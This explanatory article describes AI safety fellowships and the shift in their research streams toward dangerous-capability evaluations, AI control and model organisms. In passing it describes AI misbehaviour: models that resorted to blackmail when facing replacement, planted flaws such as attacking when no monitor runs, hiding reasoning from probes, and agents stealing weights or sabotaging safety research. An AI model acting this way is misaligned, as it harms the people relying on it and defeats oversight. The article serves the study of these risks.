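# Dangerous-capability evaluations, AI control and model organisms as research streams in AI safety fellowships

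## What are these fellowships, and what are the three kinds of research?

An AI safety fellowship is a funded program, lasting roughly three to six months, in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, which might occur because people misuse them or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. Participants, called fellows in most programs, receive a stipend and a computing budget, and they usually aim to finish with a public piece of research such as a paper.

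MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), one of the best-known fellowships, is a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London that began in late 2021. MATS counts 631 alumni. Its mentors come from AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups, and they work in streams. Each stream is a mentor or team of mentors who set their own research agenda and choose their own fellows, so two people in the same cohort can have quite different experiences.

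Three kinds of work have become major streams in MATS and programs like it. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. AI control is research on using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Model organisms are models that researchers give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to study it.

### One fellow's path through MATS

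Applicants to MATS fill in a general application and choose one or more of seven tracks, including theory, biosecurity and policy. Evaluations, control and model organisms are all part of the empirical track, which MATS defines by its use of hands-on experiments with real models. MATS describes this track as its largest and as the most common way into technical safety research.

Next the engineer applies to streams within the track, some of which are narrow. One covers dangerous-capability evaluations in biology, chemistry and materials science. Another develops monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. A third studies secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of some person or organization.

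Depending on the stream, the engineer may then go through reference checks, a coding test, a work test and interviews. MATS (2026) closed applications for its Summer 2026 cohort in mid-January and planned to send offers between mid-March and early April for a June start. It shortened the general form to an hour or two, but the forms for individual streams can take much longer. An unsuccessful applicant to an earlier cohort, who wrote *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), spent 22 hours on MATS alone: four on the general application, thirteen on stream applications, two on the coding test and three on a work test.

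The next MATS cohort, Winter 2027, runs for twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10. MATS pays fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month in technical streams, or $8,000 in non-technical streams, on compute, the processing power that experiments need. These terms have changed quickly. The Autumn 2026 cohort, which ended on December 4, lasted ten weeks and came with a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month.

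How the engineer gets a project depends on the stream. Most fellows work out an independent project with their mentor during the first weeks. The Anthropic stream, a group of mentors who share a single application, opens with a session where mentors pitch projects and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects and look for reasons the projects might fail before submitting their preferences. They are assigned projects in the second week, and the mentor who pitched a project normally becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at each milestone. In the stream on monitors for scheming, the mentor puts every fellow on the same project and holds an hour-long call with the whole group twice a week.

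MATS's *Winter 2026* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and more frequent contact over Slack. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks progress and helps when a project stalls. Research managers also give other support, including career advice and help with conference submissions. Fellows set much of the day-to-day direction themselves, and MATS discourages applicants who want a structured curriculum or tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers.

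The twelve weeks have two fixed milestones: the engineer writes a research plan or project proposal early on, and near the end presents a poster at a symposium that members of the wider field attend. In MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort, program alumni graded the research plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100.

MATS awards funded extensions of six to twelve months based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of both milestones. The extension stipend is now $7,680 a month, with continued compute, and MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply get a place. The program's advertised length is therefore a little misleading, because a fellow who goes on to the extension spends nine to fifteen months in MATS. In January 2026, MATS estimated that extensions make up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. After the Spring 2024 extension, MATS found that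 research managers had been more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and participants had to work more independently.

### LASR Labs, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program

LASR Labs, a London program, organizes its research around teams. In "week 0," participants study and criticize a handful of possible projects and then state their preferences. LASR sorts them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and every team spends the remaining twelve weeks writing and submitting one paper. A LASR participant has less freedom to explore than a typical MATS fellow but starts with a defined project and teammates.

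Constellation, a research center in Berkeley where many AI safety organizations work, runs the Astra Fellowship. Fellows in its empirical stream hear project pitches from a host organization and choose one with their mentor. As at MATS, they meet weekly with both a mentor and a research manager. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a compute budget of up to $15,000 a month, close to the MATS figure. The main differences are that Astra lasts about five months without requiring fellows to win an extension halfway, and that Constellation offers more formal support for what fellows do next. It has a team that helps them find full-time jobs, and it gives money and operational help to those who want to start an organization.

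All the mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the research follows the company's priorities. Its researchers pitch ideas, which fellows choose among and reshape, and the company provides about $15,000 a month for compute. Fellows mostly work outside the company's own systems, using open models and public interfaces, and they aim for a public result. Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that the fellowship launched in December 2024 as a six-month program for 10 to 15 people, with a focus on AI safety. At that time, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months and has five workstreams, only one of which is AI safety.

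The programs differ more in pay and visa rules than in research format. In early 2026 Anthropic offered its safety fellows $3,850 a week. For the January 2027 cohort, it lists $4,615 a week in its economics and policy workstream, or about $20,000 a month. That is roughly three times the MATS stipend, although MATS also provides housing and meals. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have, or obtain themselves, the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

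| Program and cohort | Length | Stipend | Project | Visa help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then an optional 6–12 months | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Usually individual, scoped with a mentor | Yes |
| LASR Labs, January 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | One paper per team of three or four | Yes |
| Astra, September 2026 | About 5 months | $8,400 a month | Chosen with a mentor after pitches by a host organization | Yes |
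| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | 4 months, with possible extension | $4,615 a week (economics and policy workstream) | Chosen from pitches by Anthropic researchers | No |

### Evaluations, control and model organisms

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the three kinds of research. A company wants to let a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, maintain the company's internal systems. The skills that make the agent good at this job might also enable it to attack the network it works on.

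To find out whether an AI agent can break into a computer network, evaluators might build a practice network, instruct the agent to break in, and record how far it gets. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists what such a test should look for under "cyber-offense", including finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a system, and evading detection. The paper also notes that a model serving as a coding assistant could insert subtle bugs for later use.

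The same paper, whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, drew a distinction that the field still uses. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. An alignment evaluation, which many researchers now call a propensity evaluation, measures whether the model tends to apply its abilities harmfully when it has the choice. In the invented case, an agent that breaks into the practice network when told to has shown the capability. Researchers would need a separate test of propensity to find out whether it would do so unprompted.

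Some of the first tests of this kind came from ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit. The team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), tested four simple agents built from language models on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On one of the harder ones, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 had to obtain a volunteer student's login details through a phishing email, but made a series of crucial errors. ARC Evals left its parent organization at the end of 2023 and became METR on December 4, a nonprofit that measures the autonomous capabilities of leading models.

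Despite the poor scores, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests could not rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models, and that further training of the existing ones might produce much more competent agents. A reader who commented on the announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, had coaxed ChatGPT through a task that the team's agents had not completed, counting the dogs in an image. The reader objected that what matters is whether any agent could do such things, not whether these four did. The team replied that its purpose was to lay out a method, and that solving pieces of a task with a person's help is far from completing it alone. That is a fair defense of a pilot study, but the objection applies to capability testing in general. Unlike a success, a failure doesn't establish whether a model has the capability, because the testers may have set the model up badly.

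Suppose the coding agent does well on the practice network. The company then has a tool that is both useful and dangerous, and it may have no reliable way to learn whether the agent would ever turn against it. Control researchers start from the pessimistic assumption that the agent will attack if it gets the chance, and they look for safeguards that would let it do its work but prevent it from doing serious damage. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict badly with those of the people using it.

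This approach is attractive because researchers can test it without measuring propensity. They need to know how capable the model is of getting around the safeguards, which they can investigate by having it try. Redwood Research argues that this will matter more as models get better at recognizing tests and at strategic reasoning, because good behavior in a test will then be weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. But safeguards that hold against one model may fail against a more capable successor, so researchers have to redo the work as models improve.

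Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced control as a research agenda in late 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*. According to Redwood's *AI Control Reading List*, people had already discussed the idea for some time, but systematic work and publication on it grew from that point.

One of the company's safeguards might be a detector that raises the alarm if the agent begins an attack. An agent that never attacks gives the detector nothing to find, so researchers can test the detector by training a second version of the agent to misbehave. For instance, it might attack the network whenever it finds no monitoring software running and work normally otherwise. This second version is called a model organism, a term from biology, where researchers study disease in fruit flies and mice. Because the AI researchers planted the flaw themselves,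 they know when the detector should raise the alarm and can count how often it is right.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this as a new branch of research in their August 2023 essay, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They noted that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that most worried safety researchers, in which a model deceives the people who train or supervise it. Arguments about these failures and how to fix them were largely philosophical. Building examples of them would let researchers study their causes and test remedies, and would give companies and governments firmer evidence on whether the danger was real.

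How much a model organism proves depends on how hard its makers had to push. Hubinger and colleagues described a scale of realism with four steps:

- The model shows the behavior after explicit training or prompting to do so.
- The behavior appears in a training setup that makes it especially likely.
- It appears under ordinary training.
- It appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

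The coding agent above is at the first step. It would show that an agent can behave this way, and it could be used to test the detector, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a normal agent is likely to turn out like that. The last step would provide much more alarming evidence. Negative results are informative too. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that if researchers built many deceptive models and standard training removed the deception from all of them, that would be evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice. Its authors did not expect this to happen.

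In practice, people use the term "model organism" more loosely. Among its fellows' work on model organisms, Anthropic lists a study that put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated corporate settings, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The fellows constructed the situation but not the flaw, so the study could as easily count as a propensity evaluation. Control and capability evaluation also overlap, since a control researcher who has a model attack a set of safeguards is measuring a capability. Any count of how many fellows work on each subject therefore depends partly on how the person counting defines them.

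Interpretability, an older field that is also part of the fellowship programs, explains a model's behavior from its internal workings. An interpretability researcher would try to trace the steps inside the coding agent that lead from an instruction to an attack. Fellows at Anthropic have released a tool for this, which produces graphs that partly reveal the steps a model took to reach a particular output. Researchers in the other three fields may use such tools but do not depend on them. A capability test needs only a record of what the agent did. A control researcher can put safeguards around the agent without examining its internal workings, and the maker of a model organism can change the training and observe what the resulting model does.

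In 2023 this independence was part of the case for model organisms. Hubinger and colleagues judged that interpretability was at least several years away from being able to check a model for deception, and they wanted a way to study the problem in the meantime. They also thought a model with a known deception would give interpretability researchers something to test their tools on.

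## How far did the research mix shift between 2023 and 2026?

MATS provides the clearest record of the change. In Winter 2023-24, 44% of its fellows' research was on interpretability. By Summer 2026, interpretability accounted for 8 of the 34 streams open to applicants from the empirical track, fewer than dangerous-capability evaluations (11) or control and oversight (13). Interpretability is no longer the largest area, and control seems to have gained the most. Evaluations were already common in Summer 2023, then declined before recovering.

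It is much harder to say how large these changes were, because the figures for different years count different things.

| MATS cohort | Size | Unit counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 fellows, 15 mentors | Final projects | A fifth (mechanistic only) | A third (with demonstrations) | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 fellows, 23 mentors | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% (with demonstrations) | 17% |
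| Winter 2023-24 | As above | Symposium presentations | 52% | – | – |
| Summer 2024 (plan) | About 90 fellows, 40 mentors | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% (with demonstrations) | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 fellows, 100 mentors | Streams open to the empirical track | 8 of 34 | 11 of 34 | 13 of 34 |

### The MATS cohorts

Rocket, Gil and colleagues reviewed the Summer 2023 cohort for MATS and found that a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations. A demonstration shows an audience, such as policymakers, what a dangerous model can do. A fifth of projects involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. These shares are approximate because some projects at the closing symposium fell under more than one category and not every fellow's work appeared.

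The mix was quite different in the next cohort, Winter 2023-24, when interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research, evaluations and demonstrations 18%, and oversight and control 17%. Interpretability talks filled the first day of a two-day symposium. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and announced that the following cohort would do proportionally more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

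The plan for Summer 2024 only partly matched that announcement. Interpretability would fall from 44% to 35% of fellows' research, oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%, and evaluations would stay almost unchanged at 17%. MATS based these planned shares on its priorities and the available mentors, and the actual mix may have differed.

Even on that plan, the number of people working on interpretability would have grown, though much more slowly than the number working on oversight and control. MATS expanded to about 90 fellows in Summer 2024, so a 35% share for interpretability would have meant about 32 people, compared with 28 the previous winter. The number working on oversight and control would have more than doubled, from about 11 to 24.

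The program kept growing, from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in Summer 2025 to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. Applications grew faster than places, from 461 in Summer 2023 to about 2,200 in Summer 2026. In a program that has doubled in size, a subject's share can halve even if the same number of fellows work on it. A quarter of the Summer 2026 cohort would be about 30 fellows, roughly the number who worked on interpretability in Winter 2023-24.

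The Summer 2026 stream counts come from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of application data that sorts streams by subject to test whether different kinds of stream choose different kinds of applicant. It is a working document with some inconsistencies. For example, the text at one point gives 593 applicants to interpretability streams, while the table gives 604.

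| Type of stream, Summer 2026 | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

The streams in this table add up to 35 because one of them, Shard, works on both interpretability and oversight and is listed under both.

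The three large groups of applicants overlap heavily. Only about 600 people reached this stage through the empirical track, so most people probably applied to more than one kind of stream, although applicants from other tracks could also apply to these streams. The totals are therefore weak evidence of which subject applicants liked best. However, interpretability's 8 streams drew almost as many people as control's 13, and interpretability mentors ranked a smaller proportion of their applicants. Interpretability seems to have lost its lead in the number of streams but kept its appeal to applicants.

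### Why the rows do not form a trend line

Interpretability's share of the winter 2023-24 cohort's work depends on the measure used. It was 44% of fellows' research but 52% of symposium presentations. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of talks, and roughly 8 of the 23 mentors worked on it. These measures range from about a third to just over half, a wider spread than the nine-point cut that MATS planned for the following summer.

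The series is hard to extend to later symposiums. In the 2023 and 2023-24 cohorts, fellows gave ten-minute talks on their projects. In Summer 2025, everyone took part in a poster session, but MATS invited only ten teams to give spotlight talks, based on the strength of their research plans. The share of 2025 talks on each topic would therefore reflect MATS's selection as well as the fellows' interests.

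Streams also vary a lot in size. In Winter 2023-24, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of 23 mentors (about 4%) but took 10 of the 63 fellows (16%). Without his group, interpretability's share of fellows would have been about 34% instead of 44%.

This matters for 2026 because the unsigned analysis leaves out Nanda's stream. He selects his fellows through a separate process, so his stream was unsuitable for a study of how the main process worked, but excluding it removes what has been one of the largest interpretability groups from the count. The analysis also leaves out three streams that had withdrawn by then.

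Some of the classifications could have been different. One stream listed under capability evaluations covers biological risk, security and safeguards. Another combines capability evaluations with security and adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attack). A third also covers control and monitoring, but was classified under evaluations because it lists them first. If all three were classified elsewhere, capability evaluations would have 8 streams, the same as interpretability. Control would still lead interpretability by 12 streams to 9 even if Shard counted only as interpretability and Nanda's stream were added back.

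The shares are also calculated from different totals. The earlier percentages covered the whole program, including fellows who worked on theory. The 2026 count covers only streams open to the empirical track, so it omits those that work purely on policy or theory. Research outside interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control made up 21% of the total in both Winter 2023-24 and the plan for Summer 2024, but only 3 of the 34 streams in 2026. Part of the apparent growth in evaluations and control comes from this narrower base.

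The comparison is fairer if it covers only the three categories. Interpretability fell from 56% of their combined total in Winter 2023-24 to 44% in the Summer 2024 plan and 25% in Summer 2026. Over the same period, evaluations went from 23% to 22% to 34%, and oversight and control rose from 22% to 34% to 41%.

The comparison is still between fellows and streams, but a simple estimate can show how much Nanda's absence could matter. If the other streams had taken two or three fellows each and Nanda had taken ten, as he did in Winter 2023-24, interpretability would have had about a third of the fellows in the three categories. To bring that share back to 56%, Nanda would have needed at least 45 fellows, more than a third of the entire cohort.

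Counting the applicants whom mentors ranked gives another rough check, which allows for some streams being larger than others. Of the people ranked in the three categories, 26% were in interpretability, 38% in evaluations and 37% in control and oversight, counting anyone ranked in two categories twice. These proportions are close to those for streams, except that evaluations and control are about level. Being ranked didn't guarantee an offer, because MATS put lower-ranked applicants on a waitlist.

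The fall in interpretability's share since Winter 2023-24 is therefore very unlikely to be an artifact of the counting, but its size is uncertain by ten percentage points or more. A much more precise estimate would require a list of Summer 2026 fellows by subject, including Nanda's fellows.

### Did evaluations rise only after 2024?

A third of final projects in the Summer 2023 cohort already involved evaluations or demonstrations, about the same as the proportion of empirical streams on capability evaluations in Summer 2026. If the record began in Winter 2023-24, evaluations would wrongly appear to have been a minor subject that grew rapidly after 2024.

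The share probably rose after 2024, from the planned 17% of fellows' research to 11 of 34 streams, but this looks more like a recovery than a new development. The low point may also have resulted from which mentors happened to take part. Nine of the 15 mentors in Summer 2023 did not return the following winter, among them Owain Evans, whose work included capability evaluations. Sixteen of the 23 winter mentors were new to MATS. In a cohort of about 60 fellows, a few such changes can move a category's share by ten percentage points even if the field's priorities stay the same.

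The same instability affects interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability featured in a fifth of projects in Summer 2023 and in 37% of talks in Winter 2023-24. Projects and talks are among the most comparable units in the record, and these figures suggest that the subject's share nearly doubled between two consecutive cohorts. The later decline therefore looks like the end of a long dominance if the comparison starts in the winter, but is much smaller, or perhaps absent, if it starts in the summer. In 2026, 8 of 34 streams were on interpretability of all kinds, compared with the fifth of projects on mechanistic interpretability alone in Summer 2023.

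Another problem with treating evaluations as level between 2023 and 2026 is that the older category was broader, including demonstrations and propensity evaluations as well as capability tests. Among the Summer 2023 mentors, MATS mentions alignment evaluations in describing Evan Hubinger's work and capability demonstrations in describing Jeffrey Ladish's. The 2026 category is for dangerous capabilities, though it includes some related work on security and safeguards. Dangerous-capability evaluations in the narrow sense may well have been less than a third of projects in 2023, in which case their share has grown, but the published figures don't show whether this happened.

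The growth in absolute numbers is much less doubtful. MATS had 15 mentors across all research areas in Summer 2023, and three years later it had 11 streams for capability evaluations alone.

Control has the strongest case for being new. The agenda dates from late 2023, after the Summer 2023 cohort had finished its main program, so that cohort could hardly have had a category for it. But the MATS record has no separate count for control. MATS combined it with scalable oversight in its 2023-24 figures, and the 2026 analysis also groups it with oversight. The rise from 17% of fellows' research to 13 of 34 streams could therefore reflect rapid growth in control, growth in oversight, or some of each.

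### Counts from other programs

MATS is only one program, and its mentors' interests may not be typical. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) covers MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labeled each entry in the programs' public lists of projects and mentor streams with research themes, then used the labels to examine which themes the field is steering new researchers toward.

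The method has an advantage over the MATS record because one person applied the same labels to every program. It also assumes that a listed project reflects what a senior researcher considers worth a newcomer's time, which seems reasonable. But the projects mentors offer aren't the same as the work fellows end up doing. A popular stream may take ten people, while another mentor may find no suitable applicant, as happened to one MATS mentor in Summer 2023.

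Programs are hard to pool because they count their research in different units. A MATS stream can contain several fellows with separate projects, whereas SPAR, a part-time remote program, advertises individual projects. SPAR listed 137 projects for Spring 2026, about four times the number of empirical streams at MATS that summer. A simple total of one round from each program would mostly describe SPAR. Garg's pooled data and the MATS stream counts could therefore give quite different shares for interpretability or control without either being wrong.

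SPAR's list also shows how different the mix can be outside MATS, with projects on biosecurity, verifying international agreements, the economics of AI and whether AI systems should have legal rights. Of the first 53 projects listed, SPAR tagged seven as AI control, six as mechanistic interpretability and five as evaluations. Including a separate tag for behavioral evaluation of language models, eight projects were on evaluations of some kind.

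In that sample, as at MATS, interpretability does not dominate, but the two are otherwise not very similar. The three subjects together cover a minority of the projects, and none of the five tagged as evaluations tests skills such as hacking or weapons design. The five include a benchmark of how well AI agents understand their own situation, a method for noticing early signs of scheming, and an attempt to handle models that recognize when they are being tested. Counting all five as dangerous-capability evaluations would misdescribe most of them.

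Overlapping tags are more informative than a single category, but they make shares harder to interpret. Five of the seven control projects also carry a tag for interpretability or evaluations. One of them is about how well a model can hide its thoughts from probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, so it uses an interpretability method to study a control question. The scheming project carries all three tags. If SPAR had allowed only one tag per project, the same list could have produced quite different totals.

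### What the categories miss

None of the MATS figures has a separate category for model organisms. The term was too new for the Summer 2023 cohort, and the stream analysis still did not list the subject separately by 2026. A project that builds a deceptive model could appear under evaluations, control or interpretability, depending on what the researcher does with the model afterwards.

SPAR's list includes a project titled "Building a Model Organism of Illegible Reasoning." Its mentor, Rauno Arike of the research group Aether, proposes to train a model that reasons in the hard-to-read style of some leading models, to find out what causes that style. SPAR tagged the project only as "Chain of thought," the term for the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, so counting model organism projects by tag would miss it. Another project compares bad behavior induced by a prompt with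 bad behavior trained into a model, to see whether the two look the same internally. Its tags are "Chain of thought" and "AI control," although it bears directly on how far researchers can trust model organisms.

MATS fellows have worked on model organisms for some time. MATS's list of notable results from its Summer 2024 cohort includes a study of manipulation and deception in language models trained on user feedback, which could count as a model organism, a propensity evaluation, or neither. Individual projects and streams are good evidence that fellows work on model organisms, but they are not enough to estimate the percentage who do. It is therefore not currently possible to say how quickly this work has grown relative to dangerous-capability evaluations and AI control.

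Every cohort has an interpretability category, but the work in it has changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent a year moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that stand in the way of making advanced AI safe and where its skills give it an advantage, and it judges its progress by experiment.

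Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team turned toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this work concerns misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, which the team tries to detect by inspecting the model's internal activity. The team also helps investigate incidents in which Claude models have done something their developers did not want.

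A fellow who builds that kind of detector in 2026 is using interpretability methods for a purpose very close to that of control research. In 2023, a fellow in an interpretability stream was more likely to be reverse-engineering part of a small model. The share of interpretability streams has fallen both because mentors are offering other subjects and because interpretability researchers are taking up problems that now also belong to control, but the counts don't show how much each change contributed.

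## Why did programs add these streams, and how much was due to employers?

The best-documented cause is a deliberate choice by the organizers. In 2024 MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of the program, and for its next winter cohort it accepted would-be mentors in evaluations and control at about twice the rate of those in interpretability. Employers also had a lot of influence, mostly through their staff, who advise on the choice of mentors, serve as mentors and set projects. There is much less evidence that MATS changed its subjects to fill particular jobs.

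### From advisors to projects

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust." It chooses advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. Filan and Kidd explain in *MATS mentor selection* (2025) that MATS staff have a say at every stage, but the system lets them support research outside their expertise.

Applicants choose only among streams that organizers and advisors have already approved. In Summer 2025, MATS had each mentor review applications independently. Lack of interest could leave a subject without fellows, but popularity alone can't add a stream, as interpretability's continued appeal to applicants in 2026 shows.

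MATS adopted this system for choosing mentors after the program began. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that in 2022 he picked mentors whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices. He came to see this as arbitrary. When MATS got funding to grow from about 30 participants to 60, he worried that the program could push a small field in the wrong direction.

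By Winter 2023-24, MATS executives were reviewing prospective mentors by asking how much their research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could open up a new line of research if existing ones failed. They also considered how their choices would shape the field, since MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that only about 500 people worked on technical AI safety.

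One of these considerations worked against simply following employers. MATS thought its help might add little if a mentor already had a good supply of recruits from a university or a company's own hiring. A strict policy of serving the biggest recruiters would have led it to favor such mentors.

After that cohort, MATS announced that it would cut back mechanistic interpretability. It did not mention a shortage of jobs in that subject or a surplus of jobs in evaluations and control. It also said it would set up an advisory board of senior figures to help choose mentors.

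### Choosing the Winter 2024-25 mentors

The new board first worked on the Winter 2024-25 cohort, which began in January 2025. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take about 80. The organizers therefore had far more freedom to choose subjects than a program that has to accept whichever mentors it can find.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30, and ended up with 12. The advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and recommended how many fellows each should have. The median applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

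| Track, Winter 2024-25 | Would-be mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

"AI agency" covers theoretical work on how AI agents behave, interact and acquire values. The track counts add up to 86 applicants, one fewer than the total.

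A lack of willing interpretability mentors can't explain the change that winter, because interpretability had the most would-be mentors. If MATS had accepted the same proportion in every track, it would have had 10 or 11 interpretability mentors instead of 7, and interpretability would still have been the largest track. Oversight and control would have had about 8 mentors instead of 11, and evaluations about 6 instead of 8. MATS describes the rebalancing as deliberate.

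It is less clear whether the advisors or the staff did most of the rebalancing. Of the 12 advisors, six worked on some kind of interpretability, six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only three on dangerous-capability evaluations. Advisors mostly rated applicants in their own areas, so the panel does not seem biased against interpretability. Perhaps the interpretability applicants got lower ratings, or perhaps staff rejected some with middling ratings to add variety. Average ratings for each track would help settle this, but the published breakdown covers only applications and acceptances.

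MATS at first kept the advisors anonymous in the hope of getting franker reviews. A reader objected that knowing how many advisors worked at AI companies or on control was not enough to judge whether to trust them. MATS then named the ten who agreed to be named, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any ratings they gave themselves. Even so, people from organizations that hire safety researchers helped decide what kinds of research newcomers would learn to do.

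Competition among mentors has since become much greater. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in Summer 2026 and that MATS turned down about 80% of them. That would leave about 55 mentors, fewer than the cohort's roughly 100, so he may have been counting applications, some of which covered several co-mentors.

Thirty advisors reviewed the 275 applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40% automatically. For the half in between, it used its own data on returning mentors and looked for new mentors in areas it thought deserved more support. The organizers' views about subjects matter most in this middle group.

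Their choices also affect other programs. Kidd said he passes on the names of mentors who are good enough for MATS but don't get a place, of whom there are at least a hundred. An interpretability researcher whom MATS turns down may then mentor elsewhere, which is one reason interpretability's share could fall at MATS without falling as much across the field.

### What employers needed, and when

A third of MATS projects in Summer 2023 involved evaluations or demonstrations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not exist until that November, so government jobs can't be the reason MATS introduced evaluations. That summer, the leading companies also had not yet published their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle dangerous models.

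Those frameworks came soon afterwards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and linking its safeguards to the results. Someone had to build and run the tests, so the companies had a reason to want evaluation researchers just as MATS was reconsidering its mix of research streams.

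Fellows also began to study the frameworks themselves. One project that MATS lists from its Winter 2024-25 fellows compared companies' policies and practices with a draft European code for general-purpose AI. The researchers found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. Regulation was also starting to create demand for people who understood this kind of testing.

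UK AISI had the broadest needs of the public bodies. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, criminal activity and autonomous operation, and plans for propensity evaluations. By the time it wrote the agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and 50 tasks related to whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

The institute's agenda includes a dedicated control team. The team builds test environments that resemble AI companies' internal systems and tests whether an AI agent there could steal a model's weights, leak secrets, run unauthorized copies or sabotage safety research. The institute judged that companies used only minimal control measures and that these would not be enough for much more capable models. The agenda clearly shows which problems the institute wanted people to work on. It is weaker evidence about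 recruitment, because its stated aims include outlining hiring priorities, but it lists research problems rather than jobs.

METR mainly does evaluations, and it has been connected to these programs for years. In 2024 Kidd named METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among the people whose work on capability evaluations MATS had supported. Michael Chen, a fellow in Astra's first cohort, worked with METR during the program and joined its policy team immediately afterwards, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

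There is less evidence on the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, was new, Kidd wrote that he wanted to help it hire. Constellation now lists CAISI among the employers of Astra's first cohort. This suggests that programs wanted to help staff the institute, but not that they designed streams around its vacancies.

Company safety teams did not all want the same thing. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the field puts too much emphasis on testing models before release. He thinks capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so a sudden jump between models is unlikely. He made an exception for tests of whether a model is inclined to do harm, because small changes in training can alter that inclination a lot.

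Shah was much more positive about control. He said Redwood Research's work on it had probably been more useful to Google DeepMind than any other outside research. He also expected the company to rely on control arguments in the medium term to show that its Gemini models were safe from misalignment when used internally. His comments make it hard to argue that companies were demanding evaluations and control as a package.

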